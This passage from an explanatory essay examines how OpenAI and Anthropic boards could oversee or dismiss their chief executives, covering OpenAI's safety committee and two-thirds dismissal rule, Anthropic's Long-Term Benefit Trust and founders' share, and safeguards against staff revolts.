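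A required vote before a model's release is narrower still, since it affects one decision and nobody loses a job. OpenAI has something close to this. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and then the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and it has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions.

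The committee can use that power only if it knows what is happening. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had misreported to her the legal advice about a safety review. A vote on releases cannot restrain a person who decides which models need one. The chair of OpenAI's committee now has the right to attend all its board meetings and to receive the same information as its directors. This helps, but the directors may also hear only what managers tell them.

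### Who can dismiss OpenAI's chief executive now?

Since October 2025, dismissing Altman has required a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors of OpenAI's business, according to an analysis by Musk's expert witness David Schizer, reported by Shopifreaks. Before then, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. The bylaws containing the new rule do not seem to be public.

The new rule would have made the 2023 dismissal easier, because two of the three outside directors could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. It is more of an obstacle on a larger board of outsiders. If nine directors can vote, six have to agree, rather than the five needed for a simple majority, so four can block a dismissal. A board that reaches two-thirds will at least be fairly united, which might help it hold out against a revolt.

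If the company's directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the charity could also replace them with people who would. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the charity's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The memorandum does not mention dismissing the chief executive or state how many of the charity's directors must agree to remove one of the company's. Replacing half the company's board would warn Altman that his dismissal was coming.

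Many people sit on both boards, so the charity's directors might be trying to overrule themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two of the charity's directors to be off the company's board within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the charity's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, though he may observe the company's meetings without a vote.

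Outsiders cannot yet judge how well this works. OpenAI must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the company, noted in September that the first report had not yet appeared.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's filing describes in unusual detail how the company depends on its founders. It calls the seven of them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also lists the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, among the risks for investors.

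Anthropic also tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. If that continues, a departing team would take a smaller part of the company's capability with it, because the company would keep the models. This could strengthen future boards considerably, provided enough people remain who can check the models' work.

An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through one special share, which lets them choose the other three. If all four of the trust's directors agreed to dismiss Amodei, they would presumably have the majority to do it. The trust itself has no authority over daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

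An empty seat, however, could matter as much as anything in the trust's design. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors from the trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie. It is unclear whether that rule survived the stock market listing in November, or whether it would apply to a vote on the chief executive's own job.

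The founders would be hard to defeat even with the seat filled. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. If several founders resigned in protest at a dismissal, the trust could gain formal authority just as the company lost some of its most important people.

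### Protecting a bad board

Any measure that makes it harder for staff to leave also protects directors who have made a mistake. If OpenAI's board was wrong about Altman, a strict partner agreement would mainly have helped it persist. In an interview with Stokel-Walker, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called Anthropic's reliance on a few trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the same is true of relying on any board that its staff cannot overrule.

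A partner agreement or a guaranteed share price protects a board whether its reasons for dismissing the leader are good or bad. An explanation, an inquiry or regular contact with researchers helps directors more when they have a good case, because staff who hear a weak one may be even more likely to leave. Boards should therefore probably begin with the last three measures.

A company could also attach conditions to the stronger protections. The partner's rights might be suspended for no more than 90 days, and only if the board had published its reasons and let the chief executive answer them. That would give the directors time to justify the dismissal without trapping the staff if it proved to be a mistake.

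Employees might also have less need to threaten resignation if they could object by voting. Anthropic is issuing its employees, other than the founders, a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters. In a dispute over a founder's dismissal, though, many would be voting on whether to side with the person who hired them.
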